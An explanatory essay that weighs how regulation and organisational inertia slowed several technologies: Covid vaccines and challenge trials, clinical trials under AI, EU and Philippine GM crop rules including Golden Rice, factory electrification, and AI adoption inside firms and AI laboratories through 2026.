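In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine, 11 months after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence. Vaccines normally take many years to develop. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and the American government's Operation Warp Speed took on financial risk by ordering hundreds of millions of doses in advance, so factories could start before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits.

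The circumstances were also favourable. Scientists had worked on related vaccines for years, and the virus was so common that the main trials collected enough infections in about four months. Moderna designed its vaccine in two days in January 2020, then took about six weeks to make the first doses for testing. The Cato Institute's *Human Challenge Trials Were a Missed Opportunity* complains of the months spent on trial protocols and says Moderna needed only two days to produce the vaccine, which leaves out those six weeks.

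A human challenge trial might have saved more time. In such a trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. The organisation 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* recounts that opponents worried about how little was known about the virus and about the lack of treatments. Researchers in Britain did not infect their first volunteers until 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.

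The research group AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials would have taken two months instead of four, which could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. It suggests that this might have prevented 90,000 to 110,000 American deaths if the pandemic's harm was spread evenly over time, or about 20,000 based on how much monthly deaths fell once vaccines arrived. It also describes a much more speculative plan that would have saved six months by exposing volunteers to people who were ill.

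Even a two-month saving looks optimistic. Researchers must first grow the virus to medical standards and find a dose that causes only mild illness. AI Impacts says this usually takes at least 12 to 18 months, and 8 at the fastest, yet its estimate assumes that everything would have been ready by July 2020. Eight months of preparation from March would have ended in November, when the ordinary trials were already reporting results. The saving therefore required preparation about twice as fast as the best case, or plans made before the pandemic. Earlier authorisation would also have been worth less if factories could not make more doses.

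AI Impacts attributes the caution mainly to institutional review boards, the ethics committees that must approve research on people. These boards have the same lopsided incentives as the FDA but face even less outside pressure, because they do not have to justify a refusal and researchers cannot appeal against it.

### Would very capable AI remove the wait?

Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes these delays seriously. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicted that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He rejected the idea that it would transform the world in days, because cells and animals grow at their own speed and a project such as curing a cancer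 may have an "irreducible minimum" duration.

He gives several reasons for thinking that the minimum is much shorter than current practice. He argues that most progress in biology follows from a few discoveries, such as gene editing, and that more talent could produce these at least ten times as fast. Many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any benefit. AI could also make laboratory tests good enough to replace some trials, or help create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy.

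Weaker drugs need larger trials, because the number of patients needed to show that a drug works is roughly proportional to 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of its effect. A drug that works twice as well therefore needs about a quarter as many patients. But however well a drug works, a company must treat about 3,000 patients without seeing a case of a particular side effect to be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000.

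In a 2026 interview, Amodei suggested that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which osteoporosis drugs will work, and 83.7 per cent of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, against an average of 57.8 per cent for all diseases. Yet those trials follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers must wait for enough bones to break. They cost $500 million to $1 billion, and only two drugs remain in late-stage development.

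Cheap older osteoporosis drugs also discourage investment, so slow trials are not the whole reason for the shortage. But the example shows that knowing in advance that a drug will probably work does not by itself shorten the trial. Teslo adds that AI would need far more data from human trials to make equally good predictions about other diseases. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* describes the same problem earlier in the process, where laboratory work is slow and expensive and biologists lack the measurements from which an AI could learn to simulate a cell.

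Amodei and Teslo are partly discussing different quantities. Only 7.9 per cent of drugs that enter Phase I reach the market. If AI raised this to 50 per cent, the same trials would yield about six times as many medicines, even if none ran faster. Companies could also test thousands of drugs at once, but they could not then learn from one generation of drugs before designing the next. Amodei's decade has room for only one full generation at 8.3 years each, compared with ten at one year each. His forecast is therefore plausible for diseases where a benefit shows quickly, such as infections and some cancers, but much less so for ageing or dementia.

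### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has tried to remove some avoidable delays. In April 2025 it published a plan to replace many animal tests with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue. In June it announced vouchers for drugs that serve national priorities, promising companies that receive one a decision in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. In February 2026 its leaders said that one main trial, supported by other evidence, would normally be enough for approval, where the usual standard had been two.

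The vouchers can save most of a year, but only at the end of a process that takes more than eight years. The change to one trial will probably save more money than time, since companies often ran the two trials in parallel, and the FDA had already approved many cancer drugs based on one trial.

The FDA also became stricter about some vaccines. In May 2025 it said it would want new placebo-controlled trials before approving Covid-19 boosters for healthy people under 65. In February 2026 it refused to consider Moderna's application for a flu vaccine, then changed its mind about a week later. A company planning an eight-year project has to guess which of these policies will last.

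In December 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Companies can now measure a drug's effect on every patient after about two years, instead of waiting for a small minority to break a bone. This could shorten trials more than any other change described here, but researchers spent 12 years getting it accepted. Teslo blames the delay on scattered data that companies had no reason to share, a lack of funding, and a slow, opaque procedure at the FDA. AI could have sped up the analysis, but researchers would still have needed the companies' data and the FDA's agreement.

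## Genetically modified crops in Europe and the Philippines

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant to which scientists have added genes, often from another species. Enough time has passed to check two claims Kurzweil made in 2005. He remarked that even Europe was beginning to approve GM foods, and he drew from this the broader claim, which Alan reprints, that the benefits of progress "overwhelm such reflexive antitechnology sentiments".

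### What Europe approved and what it planted

The European Union (EU) approved several GM crops in the 1990s. One was the American company Monsanto's MON810, a maize that produces a protein poisonous to certain caterpillars. Approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new ones until the EU had rules for tracing and labelling GM products. Those rules took effect in April 2004, and a month later the European Commission, the EU's executive, allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. Kurzweil was therefore right that approvals had resumed.

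The United States, Canada and Argentina had meanwhile complained to the World Trade Organization. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had operated a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003, which had caused "undue delay" in its approvals. The panel also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it had no power to require anyone to plant them.

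Since then the Commission has approved dozens of GM crops for import, mostly as animal feed. But it has approved only one more for planting, a potato that the German company BASF designed to supply starch to industry. The Commission approved the potato in 2010, BASF stopped selling it in Europe in 2012, and an EU court annulled the approval in 2013. In 2015 member states gained the right to ban an approved crop on their own territory without showing that it was dangerous. Seventeen of the 28 members did so within months, as did several regions.

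MON810 is still the only GM crop that European farmers can plant. They grew it on about 150,000 hectares in 2013 and about 50,000 in 2023, nearly all of them in Spain. In 2024 farmers worldwide planted about 210 million hectares of GM crops, roughly 4,000 times Europe's 2023 area. That total included roughly 75 million hectares in the United States, 68 million in Brazil and 24 million in Argentina.

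Kurzweil's remark about aggressive adoption in Asia was true of cotton but much less true of food. China did not license companies to sell GM maize and soya seed until the end of 2023. India has allowed only GM cotton, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Rollout of Vitamin A enhanced GMO Golden Rice in the Philippines blocked* (2024). In 2010, India banned an insect-resistant aubergine (eggplant) that its regulator had cleared a few months earlier.

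Neighbouring Bangladesh began growing the same kind of aubergine in 2014. In a randomised trial there, farmers who planted it got yields about 50% higher and spent over a third less on pesticides. As Vinge would have expected, Bangladesh adopted a crop that India had refused, but the crop's success there over more than a decade has not led India to lift its ban.

### Why refusal was easy and how it spread

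A company that wants European farmers to plant a GM crop needs a favourable opinion from the EU's food safety agency. National governments then vote, but they seldom reach the large majority required to approve or reject the crop, so the decision passes to the European Commission. The Commission usually approves imports but avoids approving crops for planting. If it did approve a crop for planting, a national government could still ban it, and supermarkets could refuse to stock food made from it.

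A crop has to get through so many decisions that it can fail even if most of the people involved are fairly favourable to it. If five parties each had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

The American seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to sell European farmers an insect-resistant maize called 1507. In 2013 an EU court ruled that the European Commission had unlawfully failed to act on the application. Nineteen of the 28 governments opposed the maize in 2014, which was too few to reject it, yet the Commission never approved it. *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, by the campaign group GMWatch, leaves out a good deal of government obstruction when it attributes the near-absence of GM crops in Europe to opposition from consumers and the market.

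Consumers had little reason to object to the obstruction. The first GM crops resisted insects or weedkillers, which helped farmers but gave shoppers nothing they could see or taste. (Shoppers were not always hostile, since a cheap, clearly labelled GM tomato purée sold well in Britain from 1996 until supermarkets dropped it in 1999.) The gain in output was also modest. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the American National Academies found that GM varieties had reduced losses to insects, but found no sign in national data that they had made American yields grow faster. Europe could therefore refuse the technology without falling visibly behind.

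Europe's import rules then affected farmers elsewhere. The EU could turn away a cargo containing traces of a GM crop it had not approved, so exporters had to worry about what their neighbours planted. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat it had developed for North America, partly because growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a famine in 2002. Its government cited health but also worried about farm exports to Europe. In his chapter, Kurzweil mocks activists for "protecting" starving Africans from such crops but does not consider this commercial motive.

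In Desmet and Parente's model of the guilds, competition weakens resistance to new technology. The model assumes that buyers don't care how a product was made. When a large group of rich customers does care, competition for their business can instead spread restrictions on the technology.

### Research moved more than it stopped

European research on GM crops shrank soon after the halt. In *Review of GMOs under Research and Development and in the Pipeline in Europe* (2003), a study for the Commission, Karine Lheureux and colleagues reported that notifications of field trials had fallen by about three-quarters since 1998. About three in five of the companies that answered their survey had cancelled GM projects in the previous four years. The fall in notifications is good evidence of the decline, because companies had to notify the authorities of every trial. The survey answers are weaker evidence,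 because companies hoping for looser rules had a reason to blame the existing ones.

Some of the work went abroad. The Swiss company Syngenta moved much of its biotechnology research from England to North Carolina in 2004. BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business from Germany to North Carolina in 2012 and stopped developing GM crops solely for Europe, though it kept laboratories in Berlin and Ghent. This counts against Heninger's suggestion that innovation usually does not move when regulation stops it in one place. But these companies already had American customers and colleagues, so moving was much easier for them than it would have been for a university group or a small firm.

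It is much harder to tell whether progress slowed worldwide. In *The Contraction of Agbiotech Product Quality Innovation* (2009), Gregory Graff, David Zilberman and Alan Bennett tracked GM crops meant to improve the food itself, such as its nutrition or flavour. They found that the number of new projects fell after the late 1990s, and they linked this to Europe's halt. The timing fits that explanation, but investors also lost interest in biotechnology generally after 2000, and many of these traits were hard to engineer.

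In surveys commissioned by the seed industry, companies reported that a new GM trait introduced between 2008 and 2012 had cost about $136 million and taken 13 years. For 2017–22 they reported $115 million and more than 16 years, while regulation's share of the cost rose from about 26 to 38 per cent. The calculation assumes that a company seeks permission to plant in two countries and to export to at least five others, so foreign import rules account for part of the cost even when the crop is grown in the United States. Nobody has estimated what the figures would have been without Europe's rules.

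Research in plant genetics shows no obvious slowdown. Researchers published the first full rice genome sequences in the early 2000s, and by 2013 they were editing plant genes with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. Much of this came out of medical and bacterial research, which European crop rules did not cover. There is strong evidence that Europe's caution delayed the farming of genetically modified crops in Europe and moved some applied research abroad, moderate evidence that it discouraged particular products elsewhere, and weak evidence that it slowed the underlying science.

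### Golden Rice

If European rules did cause deaths, Golden Rice is the most likely case. Ordinary rice grains contain no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to World Health Organization figures cited in TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, a lack of vitamin A blinds up to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and their colleagues published a method of making rice produce beta-carotene in the grain. Their first plants contained little of it, but in 2005 Syngenta announced a version with up to 23 times as much.

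Philippine regulators approved Golden Rice as food in 2019 and for planting in July 2021, the first such approval anywhere. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *From potential to progress* (2023), the first harvest, in late 2022, yielded just over 100 tons from 17 sites. The country grows around 20 million tonnes of rice a year, so this was about one part in 200,000 of the annual crop. The Philippine Rice Research Institute, which developed the local variety, had planned for Golden Rice to make up a tenth of the national crop by 2027.

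On 17 April 2024 the Philippine Court of Appeals revoked the planting permits for Golden Rice and for an insect-resistant aubergine. Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and other opponents had asked for a writ of *kalikasan*, which lets Philippine citizens sue over serious threats to the environment. According to *CA stops commercial growing of GMO crops*, a Philippine newspaper report, the court ruled this way because there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. Testing cannot provide full certainty, so a developer held to that standard can lose however much testing it does.

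The country's science academy, NAST PHL, protested in *766 more National Scientists, Academicians and top scientists signed* that the decision "unnecessarily delays" innovations that were already overdue. The research institute PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which was still reviewing the case in December 2025, according to an American government report cited by Manila Bulletin (2025).

Philippine courts had done something similar before. In December 2015 the Supreme Court stopped field tests of the aubergine and struck down all the regulations on GM crops, but it reversed itself the next year, according to Managing IP's *Philippines*. The country has also approved GM crops. Farmers have grown GM maize, mainly for animal feed, since soon after a 2002 decision that ISAAA (2026), an organisation that promotes GM crops, calls pioneering. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns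 over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* reports that by June 2026 regulators had also cleared for planting a GM rice with added iron and zinc, despite MASIPAG's objections.

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay concerns India, which has never approved Golden Rice. In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million life years over roughly a decade. They also calculated that, for its inaction to make sense, the Indian government must have perceived approving the rice as costing $199 million a year. People often misquote this figure as the cost of the delay.

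Wesseler and Zilberman treat approval as a decision that is hard to reverse, made while new information keeps arriving. A government should therefore wait until the expected benefit *B* reaches *h* times the perceived cost *C*, where *h* is larger when the future is more uncertain. A government that keeps waiting is acting as if *C* were greater than *B*/*h*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rice would bring benefits worth $400 million a year and *h* is 2. The government must then see a cost of more than $200 million a year, whether from feared health risks or from angry voters. Wesseler and Zilberman took this implied cost as a measure of the opponents' influence.

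The estimate of life years lost, which is the best measure of the loss, wrongly assumes that Golden Rice has been ready to grow since the early 2000s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that activists had little to do with the delay, because the rice had not yet performed well enough in trials. Breeders at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines had spent years on one version of the inserted genes, but reported in 2014 that rice with these genes yielded less than the ordinary variety. Indian researchers later found that the insertion had damaged a gene the plant needs for normal growth. The breeders had to start again with another version.

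Potrykus blamed regulation for most of the lost time. The two explanations partly overlap, because regulators approve each insertion separately. That made it expensive to field-test several versions at once, so choosing the wrong one delayed the project by years. Activists also destroyed a trial field in 2013, though the breeders had other sites.

The first five of the 21 years between publication and permission to plant can fairly be attributed mainly to science, since the early rice contained so little beta-carotene. Breeding problems and cumbersome trial rules together account for the next decade or so. Philippine regulators then took about four years to decide on the applications, and by December 2025 the Court of Appeals had added another 20 months of delay. Institutions clearly caused about six years of delay, minus the time a reasonable review would have needed. They probably caused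 several more years, but these can't be separated from the delay due to breeding problems. The figure of 1.4 million life years is better read as the loss from not having a finished Golden Rice, whatever the reason, than as the loss caused by the opposition.

### Europe's new law on gene editing

Newer techniques let breeders change a plant without adding genes from an unrelated species. Targeted mutagenesis alters the plant's own DNA at chosen points, and cisgenesis adds genes from plants it could breed with. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made with new mutagenesis techniques fall under the GM rules, even though varieties bred with older methods, such as random mutation by radiation, are exempt.

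The European Commission proposed a separate law for edited plants in 2023. The Commission records that the European Parliament and national governments adopted it on 17 June 2026 and that it entered into force on 16 July. Edited plants will remain under the old rules until the law applies on 17 July 2028, ten years after the court's ruling. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to European GM regulation in three decades.

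It divides the plants into two categories, as The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains:

- **NGT-1** plants have a limited number of changes that could also have come about through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them like conventional plants, although seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use them. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot qualify.
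- **NGT-2** plants have more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the GM rules, and each country may still ban their cultivation.

Breeders can patent many of these plants, but Reddie & Grose's *The NGT Plant Protection Landscape* (2026) notes that applicants in the first category must disclose the relevant patents. The Commission also has to write detailed procedures before the law can work.

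Opponents are trying to stop the law before then. Slovakia has asked the EU's highest court to overturn it, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, and German organic breeders, food companies and farm associations have challenged it in the lower EU court. Their lawyer argues in taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* that the number of altered DNA letters is a poor guide to risk, because a small change can have a large effect. He also expects pollen from edited plants to contaminate crops that farmers sell as GM-free.

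Kurzweil could cite gene editing as some support, since it avoids the objection to foreign genes, much as reprogrammed skin cells avoided the objection to using embryos. But Europe kept its farmers from using gene editing for a decade, and the restrictions on older GM crops remain, which GMWatch welcomes in *Review 606*. The loss from that decade may be modest so far, since few edited crops have reached the market anywhere.

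Trade is now spreading the EU's new rules, as it spread the old ones. After leaving the EU, Britain passed a law in 2023 that made it easier to sell gene-edited plants in England, and detailed regulations followed in 2025. CITP's *EU's greenlight on the new gene editing regulation* points out that English exporters would have had to meet EU requirements even if England had kept that system indefinitely. Under a new agreement on trade in food and plants, the EU law will apply in Great Britain from July 2028, and England will revoke its own system on 17 October 2029, according to HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026). Companies must withdraw from the English market any plants that lack EU approval by then, including those English regulators had already cleared.

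## Electric motors, computers and AI inside firms

American factory owners could buy a reliable electric motor from 1885. They needed no agency's approval to install one, and electricity companies were eager to sell them power. Yet the large productivity gains did not come until the 1920s. This case shows how slow organisations can be when nobody is trying to stop them, which is the kind of inertia More relied on in 1998.

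### Why one large motor gained little

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of factory electrification to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) gives the fullest description of what happened on the factory floor.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of every ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a room or the entire factory. Machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when that meant workers had to carry half-finished goods back and forth.

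The first factory owners to adopt electricity replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and pulleys. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the work inside went on as before.

In the next arrangement, group drive, each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent. But energy made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs, so even the largest saving lowered them by less than 1 per cent.

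### Why many small motors gained much

Unit drive put a separate motor on each machine. It usually cost slightly more to install than group drive, because the motors together often needed five to seven times as much capacity. The benefit came from removing the shafts, which let managers arrange machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the rest. Cranes could travel under the clear ceilings, and roofs no longer had to hold up heavy machinery. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its floor.

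In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, told other engineers that electric motors often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same space, machines and workers. He was summarising manufacturers' own estimates and had co-founded a company that made motors, so the figure may be too high. Better evidence is scarce because the original returns of the manufacturing census no longer exist, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

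The national figures in the table show how late the gains came. They combine Devine's data with data from *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000).

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 |
| 1899 | About 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
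| 1919 | About half | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 12 per cent between 1909 and 1919, then by 72 per cent in the next ten years. David found that this surge was closely associated with the spread of motors on individual machines. He did not think the motors were the only cause. Higher labour costs after the war also gave owners a reason to reorganise.

About forty years passed between Thomas Edison's first power stations in 1881–82 and the surge, but slow organisations caused only part of that delay. David dates the main components of a general electricity supply to around 1902. The price of power had been falling by 1.3 per cent a year, and over the following decade it fell by 6.8 per cent a year. By 1904 most engineers expected individual motors to become standard on large tools. The next fifteen to twenty years are a fairer measure of how long organisations took,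 although that period includes the First World War.

An owner with a sound building full of shafts had little reason to rebuild it, so the new layout depended heavily on companies building new factories. One shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

In a 1987 book review, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David reports that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1890 to 1966, but by only 0.04 per cent a year from 1966 to 1989. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain.

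David thought that computers in the late 1980s were at about the stage electric motors had reached in 1900. By one estimate he cites, computers provided 0.56 per cent of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. The economist Daniel Sichel had a simpler explanation, that businesses still owned too few computers to affect the whole economy much. He estimated that computers and software added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1987 and 1993.

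David objected that Sichel's account does not explain why productivity growth collapsed. But a technology that has yet to raise productivity cannot explain a collapse either, unless switching to it takes a lot of work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed that possibility in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), arguing that a firm adopting a new technology also has to retrain its staff and redesign its processes. National accounts include the wages the firm pays for this work but mostly leave out the asset it creates.

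Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make goods worth 1 unit a year. For two years, the firm moves ten of them from production to reorganising the business around a new technology.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output per worker | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

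In years 2 and 3, measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although everyone is working as usefully as before. In year 4 the firm makes 120 units, and the statistics now exaggerate its progress because it is using an asset that took 20 units of work to build. The last column deducts 5 units a year for the use of that asset. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in a J shape.

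Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that by the end of 2017, total factor productivity was 15.9 per cent above the official figure once they counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of that investment from companies' stock market values, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well investors valued those companies.

American productivity growth sped up from about 1995, as David had hoped, but only for about ten years. The theory also makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because productivity can dip both when firms adopt a technology that will eventually make them more productive and when they waste time on one that won't.

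### AI as "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply David's history to AI. They think AI may matter as much as electricity did, but that its effects will take decades to unfold.

They distinguish inventing new methods, such as large language models, from developing products that use them. A person or firm must then adopt the product. Diffusion through society comes last and may require changes in organisations, habits and laws. Invention can be fast while the other stages are slow, so their argument does not depend on AI research stalling.

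The need for safety slows the process where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Developers of self-driving cars also improved their systems through practice, but needed more than two decades because they could not let unsafe cars practise freely on public roads. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One sign it had learned to use was that a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

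Organisations are slow even where safety matters less. Much of a firm's knowledge is in its employees' heads, so an AI system may have to learn the work separately in each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. The survey is two years old and AI systems can now do far more, but the difference between trying a tool and relying on it still matters.

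### Replies, and what the two have said since

*Lab vs. Life* questions whether each round of AI progress has to wait for firms to widely adopt the previous one. AI systems might become extremely good at tasks where they get quick feedback, such as programming, and acquire general skills that let them learn other work with little practice. If so, the history of self-driving cars is a poor guide.

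*AI is not normal technology* raises the different objection that effects which begin gradually need not continue at the pace of earlier technologies. But it also says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most sharply with Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of an intelligence explosion. He considers AI's ability to improve itself the crux. They answered in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that an AI system cannot remove external barriers by improving its own design. They also thought that researchers were nowhere close to such self-improvement, but added in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened.

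The argument that external barriers slow adoption is strong for a hospital, which needs its doctors' trust and its regulator's consent however capable the software is. It is weaker where new firms can compete with old ones. The history of the electric motor suggests that new firms can adapt more easily. A new factory could use the best layout from the start, and a new firm built around AI similarly has no old working practices to change. In such markets, the speed of change depends partly on how quickly new firms can take customers from established ones.

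In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view on jobs but not on the dangers. They pointed out that their argument about slow adoption applies only to the economy, because someone who wants to use AI for an attack does not have to reorganise a company first. They also wrote that evidence was mounting that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can work for very long periods without getting stuck. They were commenting on Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916.92 from a single prompt, though the prompt turned out to be thousands of lines long.

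### What firms were doing with AI in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a rotating sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026, show the share of businesses using AI rising from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. If it kept growing at that pace, 6 percentage points a year, it would pass half in about 2031.

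That would be much faster than electric motors spread, but the two measures are very different. The Census survey counts a shop that used a chatbot once the same as a software company whose agents run all night, whereas David's figures measure how much of the work motors did.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, also from August, gives a better idea of how far large companies have got. Among firms with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said they were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The J-curve predicts this at an early stage, though it would also happen if many of the projects were bad investments. The survey should be read with some caution, because managers may not know how much AI has added to their profits and McKinsey sells advice on the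 subject.

Programming is a useful test because software firms adopted AI early and can deliver their products instantly. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang that compared how much code developers produced with how much finished software was released. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

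At the upper end, developers were producing 2.8 times as much code for 1.3 times as many releases, which is more than twice as much code per release. Some of the extra code may have improved existing products in ways that don't show up in the number of releases. Still, people have to decide what to build, check that it works and find users for it, and writing code faster does not speed up those steps. If the gain shrinks this much in software, it will probably shrink more in industries that also need equipment or permits.

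### AI inside the laboratories

AI companies face few of these barriers when they use their own tools. Their staff are experts, they can test much of the work automatically, and a mistake in an internal experiment rarely hurts a customer.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. By its own account, Anthropic changed how it works more in six months than most firms have since 2022.

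These figures need careful interpretation. A share of code measures quantity, and the study of software releases shows that more code can lead to little extra output. Anthropic used its own models to judge which work Claude had led, and people still supervised that work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

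In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, but the results suggest that AI had automated the programming in AI research better than the judgement.

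Faster research should eventually lead to faster improvement in the best models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index, and found that the top score had grown about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. But that acceleration came before most of the automation at Anthropic, and the rate has been fairly steady since. The top score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. On this evidence, AI had become much more useful inside the laboratories by September 2026 but had not yet clearly sped up improvement in the best models. Companies may need more time to turn faster research into better models.

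### Whether slow customers hold back the laboratories

Narayanan says in slides for a World Bank conference that adoption limits the speed of innovation. One reason is that developers learn from seeing how people use their products. Another is that frontier development needs enormous amounts of compute, which customers and investors have to pay for.

Disappointed customers have slowed AI research before. In the early 1980s companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that followed rules based on interviews with specialists. Many proved expensive to maintain, and in 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed. The American government cut its funding for AI at about the same time, and the field took years to recover.

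Nothing similar had happened by October 2026. According to Sherwood News, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) grew from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in August 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion at the end of September, but a rise that steep needs confirmation. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

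Amodei said Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026, according to the French technology site Clubic. The company had planned capacity for only tenfold growth.

Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. These reports give little sign that slow adoption had deprived the leading laboratories of money.

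Revenue could grow this fast while only 22 per cent of American businesses used AI because a laboratory's income depends on how much its customers use, and a few heavy users can provide much of it. Many of them are probably software companies, which can adopt the tools almost as easily as the laboratories can. A hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures does not slow the development of the most advanced AI as long as programmers keep buying more.

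This could change as AI companies' revenue grows. If the reported figures are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $135 billion a year, roughly a tenth of one per cent of world output. Another tenfold increase would take them above one per cent. They could hardly earn that much from programmers alone, so they would need far more business from the industries that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to adopt AI slowly.

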